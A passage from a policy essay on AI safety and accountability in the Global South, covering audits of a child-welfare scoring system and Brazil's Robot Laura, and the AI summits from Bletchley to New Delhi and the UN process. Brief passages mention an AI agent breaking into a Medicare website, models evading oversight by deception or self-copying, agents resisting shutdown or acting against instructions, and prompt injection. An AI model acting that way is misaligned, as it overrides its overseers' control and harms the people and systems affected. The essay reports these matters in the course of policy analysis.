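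The count needs some caution. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write for the Eticas Foundation, the non-profit arm of a company that sells AI audits, so their organisation would gain if audits became compulsory. Their comparison with the North is also loose, because they compare the count with the number of British firms that sell AI assurance (524), not with the number of audits those firms have published, which may be small.

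Academic work provides better evidence of a northern bias. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms and found that 84% used Western samples, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. In any case, the shortage is too large for these doubts to matter much. Even if the true number of southern audits were five times higher, most of the 234 Latin American systems would still lack one.

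### A system that scored 3.9 million children

Galdon Clavell and Magaard say four failures recur in the systems they have examined. All four appear in a single audit, and the paper offers much less evidence of them elsewhere. The audit examined a Latin American government's system that scores 3.9 million children so that local offices know which cases to look at first. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard now describe the findings without naming the country.

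The model estimated how likely a child was to enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family, but its users understood the score as the risk that the child's rights would be violated. A child in great danger could therefore get a low score if the agency had never noticed them. The developers had tried five possible targets and kept the one that the model could predict best.

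The system also gave monthly scores to 16- and 17-year-olds and to children with no information about their parents, although the developers had left both groups out of the training data.

Leaving out sensitive data did not remove bias either. Indigenous children got higher risk scores than other children, even though the model had no variable for indigenous status. Without that variable, the people running the system could not easily monitor the difference.

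The remaining failure was a performance figure that made the system look much better than it was.

### What rarity does to a performance claim

Suppose a screening program flags 90% of the people who have a disease and correctly clears 90% of those who don't. At a specialist clinic, 10% of patients have the disease. Among 1,000 of these patients, the program flags 90 of the 100 who have it and 90 of the 900 who don't, so half the people it flags have the disease.

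A health ministry then buys the program for villages where 1% of people have the disease. Among 1,000 villagers, it catches 9 of the 10 sick people but wrongly flags 99 of the 990 healthy ones. Only 9 of the 108 alarms, about 8%, are right, even though the program hasn't changed.

The child-welfare model dealt with something rarer still, because only about 3 children in 1,000 were separated from their families. It flagged the 5% of children with the highest scores and caught 73% of those who were separated. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not report what share of the alerts was right, but their figures imply an answer:

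| | Clinic | Villages | Child-welfare model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Real cases | 100 | 10 | 300 |
| Cases caught | 90 | 9 | 219 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 | 4,781 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50% | 8% | 4% |

The model's headline score was an AUC of 0.94, meaning it had a 94 percent chance of ranking a randomly chosen child who was separated above a randomly chosen child who was not. AUC does not depend on how rare separation is, so it can stay high even when 22 of every 23 alerts are wrong. Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry more about the children the model misses. A caseworker who reads 0.94 as "94 percent accurate" may ignore a child without an alert, although the model missed about one in four of the children who were separated.

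The model's alerts were right about fifteen times as often as random picks, which would have been right only 0.3% of the time. Some of the "false" alarms may have led an office to a family that needed help. Being right 4% of the time may be good enough if a social worker then offers support, but not if officials treat the parents as suspects.

Differences in prevalence can also benefit a developing country. If tuberculosis is more common there than in the developer's country, a larger share of a screening program's alarms will be correct. Either way, the buyer needs local figures, which the developer's tests at home cannot provide.

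### The Robot Laura audit

Robot Laura, a Brazilian system, warns hospital staff when a patient is likely to get worse. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura* (2021), which presents Eticas's audit, explains that the system was trained on about 121,000 visits to six hospitals. It uses five sets of vital signs taken over 24 hours to estimate the chance that the patient will die in hospital. Each hospital's medical team sets the threshold for high risk. By 2021 the system had analysed more than 8.6 million visits at 40 hospitals and clinics.

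In an earlier study, the best algorithm tested for this task did far better than a standard warning score, with an AUC of 0.961 against 0.697. But its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases caught, was only 0.671 out of 1. No previous study had checked whether Laura worked equally well for different groups of patients.

Eticas tested Laura on 2,874 records from a hospital in southern Brazil. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, Laura predicted roughly twice as many deaths as occurred. Its developers intended this because they preferred false alarms to missed patients. But among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of the alarms about men were correct, compared with 39.3% of those about women. The system was also more likely to miss women of that age who were in danger. Eticas recommended that hospitals warn their staff about this and that the developers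 recalibrate the model. Because the records came from only one hospital, the exact figures for younger women may not hold elsewhere.

According to the Inter-American Development Bank's blog, the developers took part in the audit voluntarily. The bank chose to publish the results, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the audit the only fully published one of its kind in the region. Outsiders learned about the problem only because both the company and the funder cooperated.

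### Is money the cause?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are rare in the South because nobody pays for them, and that auditors would appear if somebody did. With GIZ, Germany's development agency, Eticas carried out thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and Asia, including one of a landslide-warning system in Rwanda. Small teams did the work on modest budgets and found something to fix every time. Yet Brazil's national AI plan, worth about $4.25 billion, sets aside less than 0.5% for oversight. A dozen or so institutions provide most of the funding for AI in development, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of none that requires an independent evaluation.

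Their own cases only partly support this explanation. The child-welfare audit had funding but stayed secret for six years. Amnesty had the money and staff to audit Samagra Vedika but could not get access to the system. The obstacle was power over publication in the first case and over access in the second.

They also call state capacity "the binding constraint", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that capacity follows funding. A grant can pay for an auditor who finds that landslide warnings never reach the villages, but the government still needs people who can deliver the warnings and evacuate the villagers.

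Their remedy is better than their diagnosis, because it uses money as leverage. They want funders to make independent evaluation a condition of every grant or loan and to include its cost in the project's budget. Evaluators would study how a system affects people, and the contract would require in advance that the results be published, whatever they turn out to be. Funders would also add AI risk to their existing project checks and pay for tests and data that don't tie a country to one vendor.

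Conditions like these have worked elsewhere. Medical journals began refusing papers on unregistered trials in 2005, and registrations at the main American registry tripled within two years. But a rule without enforcement may achieve little. New York City requires employers to have their hiring algorithms audited for bias, yet Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of the employers covered published an audit.

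### Why developing countries need frontier tests too

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue in a Brookings commentary, *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, that frontier testing matters to developing countries too. In 2022 criminals attacked more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies with ransomware, which locks up an organisation's data until it pays. The government declared a national emergency, and the attack cost the economy about 2.4% of annual GDP. Wiaterek and colleagues expect frontier AI to make such attacks more frequent and more severe.

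The Costa Rican attack came before today's models, so it shows how much damage a weakly defended state can suffer, but not what AI adds. The United Nations panel provides some evidence of that, describing a frontier model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The panel also considers the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because its defences are weaker. A flaw in widely used software affects rich and poor countries alike, but a ministry with two security staff will probably take longer to install the fix. A test that stops a developer from releasing a dangerous hacking tool could therefore protect Costa Rica more than it protects the United States.

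Wiaterek and colleagues also argue that safety helps innovation, because people adopt technology they trust and investors prefer predictable rules. Their best example is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile payment service, whose security and institutional backing reassured users. This is a useful reply to African governments that put development first. But M-PESA earned trust by keeping customers' money safe in Kenya, so the example supports careful deployment and gives no reason to think that Kenyans would adopt AI faster because someone had tested whether a model could help make biological weapons.

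### Who should do the testing

Orembo wants Africa to produce its own evidence about safety. She doubts that each of its 54 countries could build a sophisticated testing body, and proposes a regional institute under the African Union that would pool experts. Segun and colleagues also want an African institute, and the United Nations panel suggests that national and regional institutes could help build capacity. *Who will decide whether AI is safe for Africa?*, published in The Business & Financial Times in December 2026, similarly called on African governments and businesses to learn to evaluate AI independently.

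A regional institute could test models in languages that no single government could cover, but it would be far from most of the places where systems fail. Orembo would therefore involve civil society groups, which often see harm before officials record it. Like existing safety institutes, an African institute would usually need companies' consent to test closed models.

Orembo reports that Kenya instead takes part in the international network of AI safety institutes, and that its Communications Authority has set up a regulatory sandbox where companies try out new AI applications under supervision. Membership gives Kenya a say in how others test frontier models. It will do little for a Kenyan who loses a benefit, because the network's institutes were designed to examine frontier models and do not monitor systems in use, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out. The sandbox comes closer to helping,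 although Orembo says Kenya still needs the technical capacity to test imported frontier systems itself.

Funders could act fastest, since they can change a contract without waiting for a parliament or a treaty. Their conditions would cover the child-welfare and farming systems that development money pays for, but not software that a government buys with its own tax revenue or a free translation tool that a nurse opens on her phone. The conditions would also give foreign donors more say over southern governments. Galdon Clavell and Magaard see this danger and insist that auditors in the region do the auditing.

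The three proposals would cover different systems, so a country could reasonably want all three. None by itself gives a remedy to a person who has been harmed. The African institute could find that a welfare program makes too many mistakes, and a funder could publish the finding, but a family whose payments the program cut off would still need an office or court with the power to restore them.

### One word for two kinds of danger

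Orembo wants "safety" to cover what happens after deployment. The United Nations panel takes a similar view of testing, holding that evaluators must examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users. This makes sense for frontier risks too. OpenAI had given the agent that broke into the Medicare website internet access without the safeguards on its public models, so the risk came from the way OpenAI ran the agent as well as from the agent's abilities.

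So Orembo's distinction does not match the division between frontier safety and accountability. The Tigrinya mistranslation is a defect in a model, but no frontier test covers it. The Medicare breach was a failure of control, but it depended on how one company had set up its agent.

Looking at deployment can also bring the safety and accountability agendas together in practice. When Eticas assessed a chatbot that advises farmers in Kenya and India, it asked who would be responsible for bad advice, a standard accountability question. It also found no structured defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. Security researchers worry about the same weakness in the most capable agents.

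But a wider definition can hide differences that matter. Wiaterek and colleagues already use "safety" for everything from catastrophic misuse to bias and lost jobs, which is how the example of a payment service can end up supporting an argument for taking frontier risks seriously. The institutes are also far too small to examine every welfare and credit system on top of their current work. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average institute's budget at about $10 million, with a few dozen staff.

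Evaluators can avoid much of this confusion by stating what they tested, in which languages and for which uses. A certificate might record that a model refused English and Swahili requests for help with biological weapons, and that nobody had tested it on medical translation or benefit claims. A Kenyan health minister could then see that she needed another test before putting the model in a clinic.

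## How did the framing shape the summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi?

Kenya has endorsed a text at each of the four international AI summits so far. In 2023 it joined a warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The text it endorsed in 2026 does not contain the word "risk". A common interpretation is that the concerns of the Global South won out over safety, a northern concern.

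None of the summit texts binds anyone. The summits still matter because they attract heads of government together with the chief executives of the largest AI companies, who ignore most other meetings on AI governance, as the AI Now Institute notes. Press reports and think tanks give conflicting numbers of signatories. These figures come from the texts and lists that governments published:

| Text | Countries | Other endorsers | African countries | Uses of "accountability" | Human rights mentioned |
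|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28, and New Zealand from October 2024 | EU | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | 10 | EU | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | EU | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | EU, African Union Commission | 7 | 0 | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 | EU, IFAD (a UN agency for farming) | 12 | 0 | No |

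### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain named the first meeting the AI Safety Summit and kept it small and closed. China, India, Brazil and Indonesia attended, so it was not purely northern, but the only African governments there were those of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, covered both safety and accountability, but not equally. The participants noted that organisations already used AI in housing, employment and justice, and called fairness, accountability, bias and privacy "critically important". Their plan for joint work, however, covered only frontier AI. They would build a shared scientific understanding of its risks, and each government would develop its own policies and testing tools. They welcomed existing organisations' work on the other harms.

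This division of labour was defensible, because UNESCO and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, already had principles on AI ethics, while no comparable body dealt with frontier risk. But the company executives came to Bletchley Park, and people who wanted to question them about present harm had little chance. AI Now says that the summits have consistently reserved the second day for closed talks between governments and industry, with very few civil society groups present. It also says that the British emphasis on bioweapons and killer robots set off a heated debate about the harms AI was already causing. The protesters objected to both the subject and the guest list. At this stage people were divided mainly over the two agendas, and much less between North and South.

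The summit left behind two institutions: Britain's AI Safety Institute, which other countries soon copied, and the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The review began as a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, which ministers described to the UK Parliament as a way to build a shared understanding of the risks. Segun and colleagues later borrowed the review's headings for Africa.

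### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together and added innovation and inclusivity to safety as goals. They also split the participants. On the first day, leaders of ten rich countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration and promised to build a network of AI safety institutes. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries, including India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, agreed to a longer statement.

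Later accounts have confused the two groups. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a review of the whole summit series, counts nine countries and lists India as a notable omission. But it names ten countries, and India's minister joined the statement a day later. China endorsed neither text.

The ministers' statement is the most balanced of the five texts, though few people remember it. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reproduces it in full. The ministers discussed models that might help someone build a chemical weapon, or that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves, and promised to work out when such risks become severe. They also encouraged developers and deployers to "assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy adverse impacts",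 and wanted safety tests to account for different languages and cultures. The word "remedy" is the nearest any summit text comes to redress, though the ministers only encouraged it.

The companies made more specific promises. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later. Each company would publish a framework that defined what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. The UK government announced that a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level. The frameworks were due before the Paris summit in early 2025.

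Ten months after that deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published policy. Samsung, Zhipu and the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute had promised to publish one but were not among the twelve. Because the companies set and policed their own thresholds, the commitments produced some explanations but, in Bovens's terms, no forum that could impose consequences. AI Now similarly complains that voluntary promises can create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before.

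### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit, brought in India as co-host and invited participants from more than 100 countries. In their summit statement, the governments turned to jobs, energy use, the digital divide and AI in the public interest. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a copy naming 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists only 57 countries because it leaves out Cambodia and prints Estonia twice. It also lists organisations such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face, which helps explain why some reports mention more than 60 signatories.

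Paris moved the series closer to the accountability agenda in substance. Its statement is the only one of the five texts to name market concentration, the starting point of the political-economy argument, as something to avoid. It also refers to consumer protection and dialogue between employers and workers. Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, India and Chile were among the nine founders of a public-interest AI platform that would support shared data, computing power and audits. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* reports a $400 million investment in the associated fund, Current AI, and 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, in a new coalition on AI's environmental effects.

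But the word "accountability" had disappeared, and safety had shrunk to a short passage praising the earlier summits. AI Now recalls that many campaigners wanted France to tackle the dominance of the largest technology firms, because a public-interest AI sector would otherwise have to compete in a market rigged against it. The lasting news coverage was of President Macron boasting about French AI companies.

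The United States and Britain refused to endorse the statement. Reuters reported that the American government gave no immediate reason, but the vice president's speech suggests that it thought the Paris summit favored too much regulation. Vance (2025), in *Remarks*, told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. Britain, by contrast, said that the statement lacked clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security.

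### India's case for a different summit

India held the fourth meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. It was the first in a developing country and by far the largest. Attendance estimates range from 300,000, in Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), to about 600,000, in the collection by Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India, a New Delhi think tank. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale*, whose contributors attended, describes the summit as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

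The crowds were intentional. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, said that India wanted to democratise the summit and give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. The government made a similar argument about the technology. In the declaration that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, the participants say that AI's promise is "best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". A country needs affordable connections and computing power before it can share in those benefits. India also wanted to spread applications that already work. One example in the Carnegie India collection is Adalat AI, which Indian courtrooms use and African ones are now trying out. The courts share a common-law tradition, and the software needs few resources.

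This case is serious because people in a village without a doctor may lose more from having no diagnostic software than from having imperfect software, and the earlier summits had little to offer them. India also describes its approach as a "third way" between those of the United States and China. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute told NBC News, in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, that India was the country that most confidently rejected the idea of AI as a race between those two powers.

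Before the summit, AI Now doubted that this third way would amount to much. India wanted strategic autonomy but depended on large American firms for infrastructure. OpenAI, Google and others were expanding there, largely by adapting their existing models to Indian languages and uses. This gave India customers and start-ups but not control. AI Now predicted that "democratisation" would come to mean more computing power and a chatbot for everyone, and that the summit would avoid asking who owned them.

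### Who endorsed the New Delhi Declaration

The ministry's list has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and IFAD. India's technology minister first announced 86 countries and two organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit:88 Countries Endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), and others joined over several days. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February. Colombia then brought the total to 92. Research ICT Africa ("88 countries") and Carnegie India ("ninety-two countries, the EU, and the IFAD") both mistake the total for the number of countries.

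Research ICT Africa also writes that 75% of the signatories came from the Global South and 35% from the Global North, figures that add up to 110%. The 75% figure must be wrong, since 36 of the 90 countries are European, including all 27 members of the EU.

The list includes the United States, Britain and the rest of the G7, as well as China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Singh takes this breadth as proof that a developing country can set the terms of a major technology negotiation and win wide agreement. But wide agreement is easier to win when a text requires very little. Britain had criticized the Paris statement as unclear about global governance, yet it endorsed the New Delhi text, which contains even less on the subject.

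Some Southern governments did not follow India either. Nigeria and South Africa had endorsed the Paris statement, but neither is on the New Delhi list. Argentina and Barbados are also missing. The list does not show whether a missing government refused, stayed away or never got round to endorsing, but these absences weaken the claim that New Delhi represented the Global South.

### What the declaration asks of anyone

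The New Delhi summit produced nothing binding on redress, labour or liability. The words "redress", "liability", "rights" and "accountability" do not appear in its declaration, while "voluntary" appears ten times. The governments mostly "take note of" or "recognize" projects. Workers get voluntary principles on retraining and a handbook for governments on preparing the workforce. These may help a call-centre employee find another job, but they give her no say over whether her employer replaces her. The people who review violent material for AI companies get nothing specific.

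The most practical results concern shared resources. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI would widen access to computing power and data, but by Singh's count only 25 countries and organisations endorsed it. The Global AI Impact Commons is a public collection of AI projects that have worked, with details of their cost, staff and partners, so that other governments can copy them. Mittal and Singh, who describe it in the Carnegie India collection, disclose that their institute helped the working group behind it. They would like it to include failures too, such as projects that harmed users or were quietly abandoned. That would make it useful to accountability researchers as well as buyers, though few ministries will volunteer their own failures.

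Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, also made two voluntary commitments. They would publish anonymous, aggregated data on how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs. They would improve testing in neglected languages and cultural settings, partly by helping create datasets and benchmarks. The second commitment left them "flexibility" over methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

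The language commitment is the New Delhi summit's best contribution to both agendas, given errors like the Tigrinya mistranslations. But the companies promised to test without saying what they would do about a model that failed, whereas in Seoul they had at least promised to stop if a model was too dangerous.

### The money

The investment pledges were far larger than all of this. Singh and colleagues put them at more than $200 billion, and India's technology minister claimed over $250 billion for infrastructure alone, according to NewsX. Two Indian conglomerates account for most of either figure. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani Enterprises pledged $100 billion by 2035. These are promises, some spanning nearly a decade, and the money would mainly build data centres in India, so a government in Malawi or Bolivia would gain little from it directly.

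They also raise new accountability problems. In the Carnegie India collection, Ranjan estimates that Indian data centres will use 358 billion litres of water a year by 2030, up from 150 billion in 2025. Most of the centres are in five urban areas that are already among the country's most water-scarce. Developers can build them without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment, and there is no penalty for ignoring the government's guidelines on efficient energy use. At the summit, India signed up to principles on resource-conscious AI, but these are voluntary, so residents who lose their water supply cannot enforce them.

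Research ICT Africa wanted a summit for the Global South to succeed, but was disappointed by New Delhi. It judged the governance commitments minimal and "operationally thin", and thought investment had overshadowed any binding agreement. Paris had produced an environmental coalition and Seoul a network of safety institutes, but New Delhi created no new alliance among middle powers. Research ICT Africa had also wanted a different safety agenda, one that holds developers accountable, from a system's design until after its release, for discrimination, targeted hatred and damage to elections.

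### What the United States supports and rejects

The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but the head of its delegation attacked global governance at the same summit. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He accused international forums, including the UN Global Dialogue, of maintaining a general atmosphere of fear. He argued that AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people, and that regulators should adapt existing rules sector by sector.

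The two positions are compatible, since the declaration is entirely voluntary and sets up no authority. Brookings reads the endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept non-binding cooperation while opposing international rules and new international bodies. That is plausible, but endorsing a text that requires nothing is weak evidence of a wish to cooperate. The American safety institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, still convenes the international network of such institutes, which is better evidence.

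Kratsios also turned the supposed North-South divide into an argument against safety. He said a focus on "speculative risks" entrenches established companies and "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". Nigeria's vice president made a similar argument to the General Assembly seven months later. But Kratsios rejected the accountability camp's agenda too, dismissing climate and equity as "risk-focused obsessions" that serve as excuses for bureaucracy. On his account, both agendas hinder growth. Within the United States, he did support a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property, because the public would otherwise not trust AI.

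Kratsios offered developing countries American technology. Under the American AI Exports Program, a government could build what he called sovereign AI from American chips, cloud services and models, and keep its sensitive data at home. Several American agencies would help poorer buyers with financing, and the Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, would supply technical staff. Another programme would include a partner country's own AI companies in the package.

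This offer answers much of the development agenda more concretely than the declaration does. A health ministry that wants working software next year may reasonably prefer it to a declaration. But Kratsios was also selling American technology, and a country that runs its hospitals on another country's chips and models has limited room to disagree with the supplier, even if it owns the facilities. The United States is also leading work on security standards for AI agents. If those standards spread along with its exports, many countries will in practice follow rules they had no part in writing, even though no global body imposed them.

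### Did safety lose and the South win?

The first half of the common reading has some support. Bharadwaj, in the Carnegie India collection, counts 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul Declaration, 6 in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's. The Paris count reaches six only by including the adjective "safe" and the title of the Bletchley summit, but the decline is still clear. The working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed an AI Safety Commons, a store of testing tools, and the New Delhi declaration describes what seems to be the same project as the "Trusted AI Commons".

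Yet practical work on safety continued outside the declarations. In New Delhi, Bengio presented a new edition of the International AI Safety Report, which covers AI agents and the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, and acknowledges that many tests are still immature. The network of institutes and the companies' frameworks also survived. Brookings concludes that safety persists as a problem of testing and standards. Less was also lost than the early declarations suggest, because Bletchley and Seoul had not obliged companies to do anything.

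The timing does not fit a southern victory either. Safety had already lost its leading place at the Paris summit, where the French president wanted investment and the American vice president wanted deregulation. Accountability was dropped from the texts at the same summit, a year before India hosted one alone. The rich countries that endorsed the New Delhi text did not need persuading to put growth first. Britain had renamed its AI safety institute, and the European Commission had proposed changes to the EU's AI Act in November 2025, partly to promote innovation.

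Southern groups also got different results. The summit adopted the language of ministers who wanted access to AI and, in India's case, attracted a great deal of money. Research ICT Africa and the campaigners who wanted limits on surveillance or a right of appeal got neither. The focus on adoption and investment pushed both frontier safety and accountability out of the declaration, and the development agenda mostly produced voluntary projects and encouragement to buy AI.

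Once people accepted the framing of safety as a Northern concern, a host could more easily drop it as a courtesy to the South, without having to explain why accountability was dropped too. India's diplomats may well have had a simpler motive, since strong language on safety or rights would probably have lost them the American endorsement, and perhaps others.

### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit, themed "Bridging Innovation and Trust", in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after that in 2028. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the two priorities as using AI for prosperity for all and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", which brings back the word "safe". Switzerland Global Enterprise's earlier *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025) listed human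 rights and fundamental rights as one focus, but the official outline of August 2026 mentions neither.

The Swiss government has opened the preparations to civil society, researchers and businesses as well as governments, through consultations and events called Road to Geneva. It has also appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to help shape the summit and its results.

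Bharadwaj suggests that the Geneva summit discuss an international institution modelled on CERN to audit AI models. It would offer developing countries and start-ups independent tests, including tests for local conditions, that only large companies and a few governments can now afford. Orembo's regional institute could use it for frontier tests that the institute could not afford to run itself. Bharadwaj thinks the leading AI powers have little interest in a global watchdog like the one for nuclear energy, so the institution would probably have no power to inspect. Unlike CERN, whose member states own the machines they study, an AI institution in Geneva would have to ask OpenAI, Google or Anthropic for access to their models.

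## What has the divide done to the United Nations process?

The host of an AI summit decides whom to invite and what to discuss, whereas the United Nations has to include all 193 of its member states, most of them developing countries. If frontier safety were a northern concern and accountability a southern one, the disagreement should be easiest to see at the UN.

### A panel of experts and a meeting of governments

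The General Assembly approved Resolution 79/325, which is behind the current process, in August 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The resolution set up the UN Scientific Panel and the UN Global Dialogue.

The panel's 40 members assess the evidence on AI but do not recommend policies. They were selected from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). They serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. Eight come from African countries, whereas only three African governments attended the Bletchley Park summit. The co-chairs are Bengio, from the frontier-safety side, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist known for her work on disinformation and press freedom.

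In the Dialogue, governments discuss what to do about the evidence, and companies, researchers and campaign groups can register to attend. The delegates share ideas and experience but do not make rules. The arrangement may also be short-lived. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the General Assembly gave the panel three years but has so far authorised only one more Dialogue.

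### One assessment for three agendas

The United Nations panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Dialogue. The report covers seven subjects, including the science of AI, security, human rights and child safety. A single summary covers sexual deepfakes, chatbots linked to deaths, AI agents that act against instructions, and novices who might misuse AI in biotechnology.

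The panel connects these dangers to development through capacity, arguing that the "AI divide" is about more than access. A health ministry that subscribes to a foreign model has access, but it may have nobody who can test the model, no legal power to restrict it and no alternative if the supplier withdraws it. The panel says a country in this position risks "losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit". It cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

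This is a good argument for treating the three agendas together, because a government without evaluators cannot check either a frontier agent or a welfare program. But the government still has to decide which kind of evaluator to hire first. The panel doesn't advise on this because, as Tanner and colleagues explain, its co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations, to avoid politicising the evidence.

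The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma," in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late. The dilemma is worst for catastrophic risks, where conclusive evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Evidence of discrimination or wrongful benefit cuts builds up case by case, as long as somebody records it. Even so, human rights advocates who met in Geneva on 8 July did not want to wait for scientists to agree either. Global Network Initiative's summary of the meeting, *Governing AI Together* (2026), reports that they wanted policymakers to use the harms that campaigners had already documented.

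The panel also found dozens of governance instruments in use that seek to build ethics and human rights into AI, but found that they rarely measure real-world effects. It plans a separate brief on how well these instruments work, and its first full report is due in 2027.

### Four themes in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Attendance figures differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. All 193 states could attend, but on these figures some 20 or 30 did not.

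The Dialogue still reached many governments that the summits had missed. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* lists the four themes, which seem at first to separate the agendas neatly:

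| Theme | Subtitle | Closest agenda |
|---|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical dimensions | Parts of all three |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity-building, access and digital foundations | Development |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Interoperability and compatibility of approaches | Frontier safety, in part |
| Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights | Transparency, accountability and human oversight | Accountability |

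The subtitles complicate this. Interoperability means making national rules and tests compatible so that one country can rely on a test done in another, which is as useful for medical software as for frontier models. Human oversight came under human rights, but it includes whether a person can stop a system, which is the main worry of people who fear losing control of AI, so a delegate who wanted to discuss an agent that resists shutdown had reason to attend both sessions.

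The consultations before the meeting showed a different division, between governments and other groups. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

So the clearest disagreement was between governments and everyone else. This disagreement fits the evidence that southern governments put development first, although the published ranking does not separate rich countries from poor ones. It is weaker evidence about frontier safety, because the UN's broad sense of "safety" could mean reliable hospital software or the containment of a dangerous agent.

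Speakers at the Dialogue also had different priorities. Guterres asked for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, a pledge on child safety and controls on autonomous weapons. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty. Roberto Viola, speaking for the EU, wanted a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called on governments to carry out their existing commitments, with funding and measurable progress.

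### What southern campaigners asked for

Two coalitions of campaigners, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, went much further than the South Centre. APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) lists their five demands:

- an end to "AI extractivism", meaning the use of southern labour, minerals, land, energy and water for an industry that gives southern communities little say or benefit
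- common but differentiated responsibilities in international cooperation on AI
- action against corporate impunity in the supply chains for data and AI
- rules on data that serve global equity
- investment in global public computing power.

The second demand borrows a principle from climate negotiations, that all countries have a duty to deal with a shared problem, but those that did more to cause it and have more money must do more. For AI, the principle might mean that the United States and China pay for most of an international testing system, while Malawi contributes local knowledge and a small fee.

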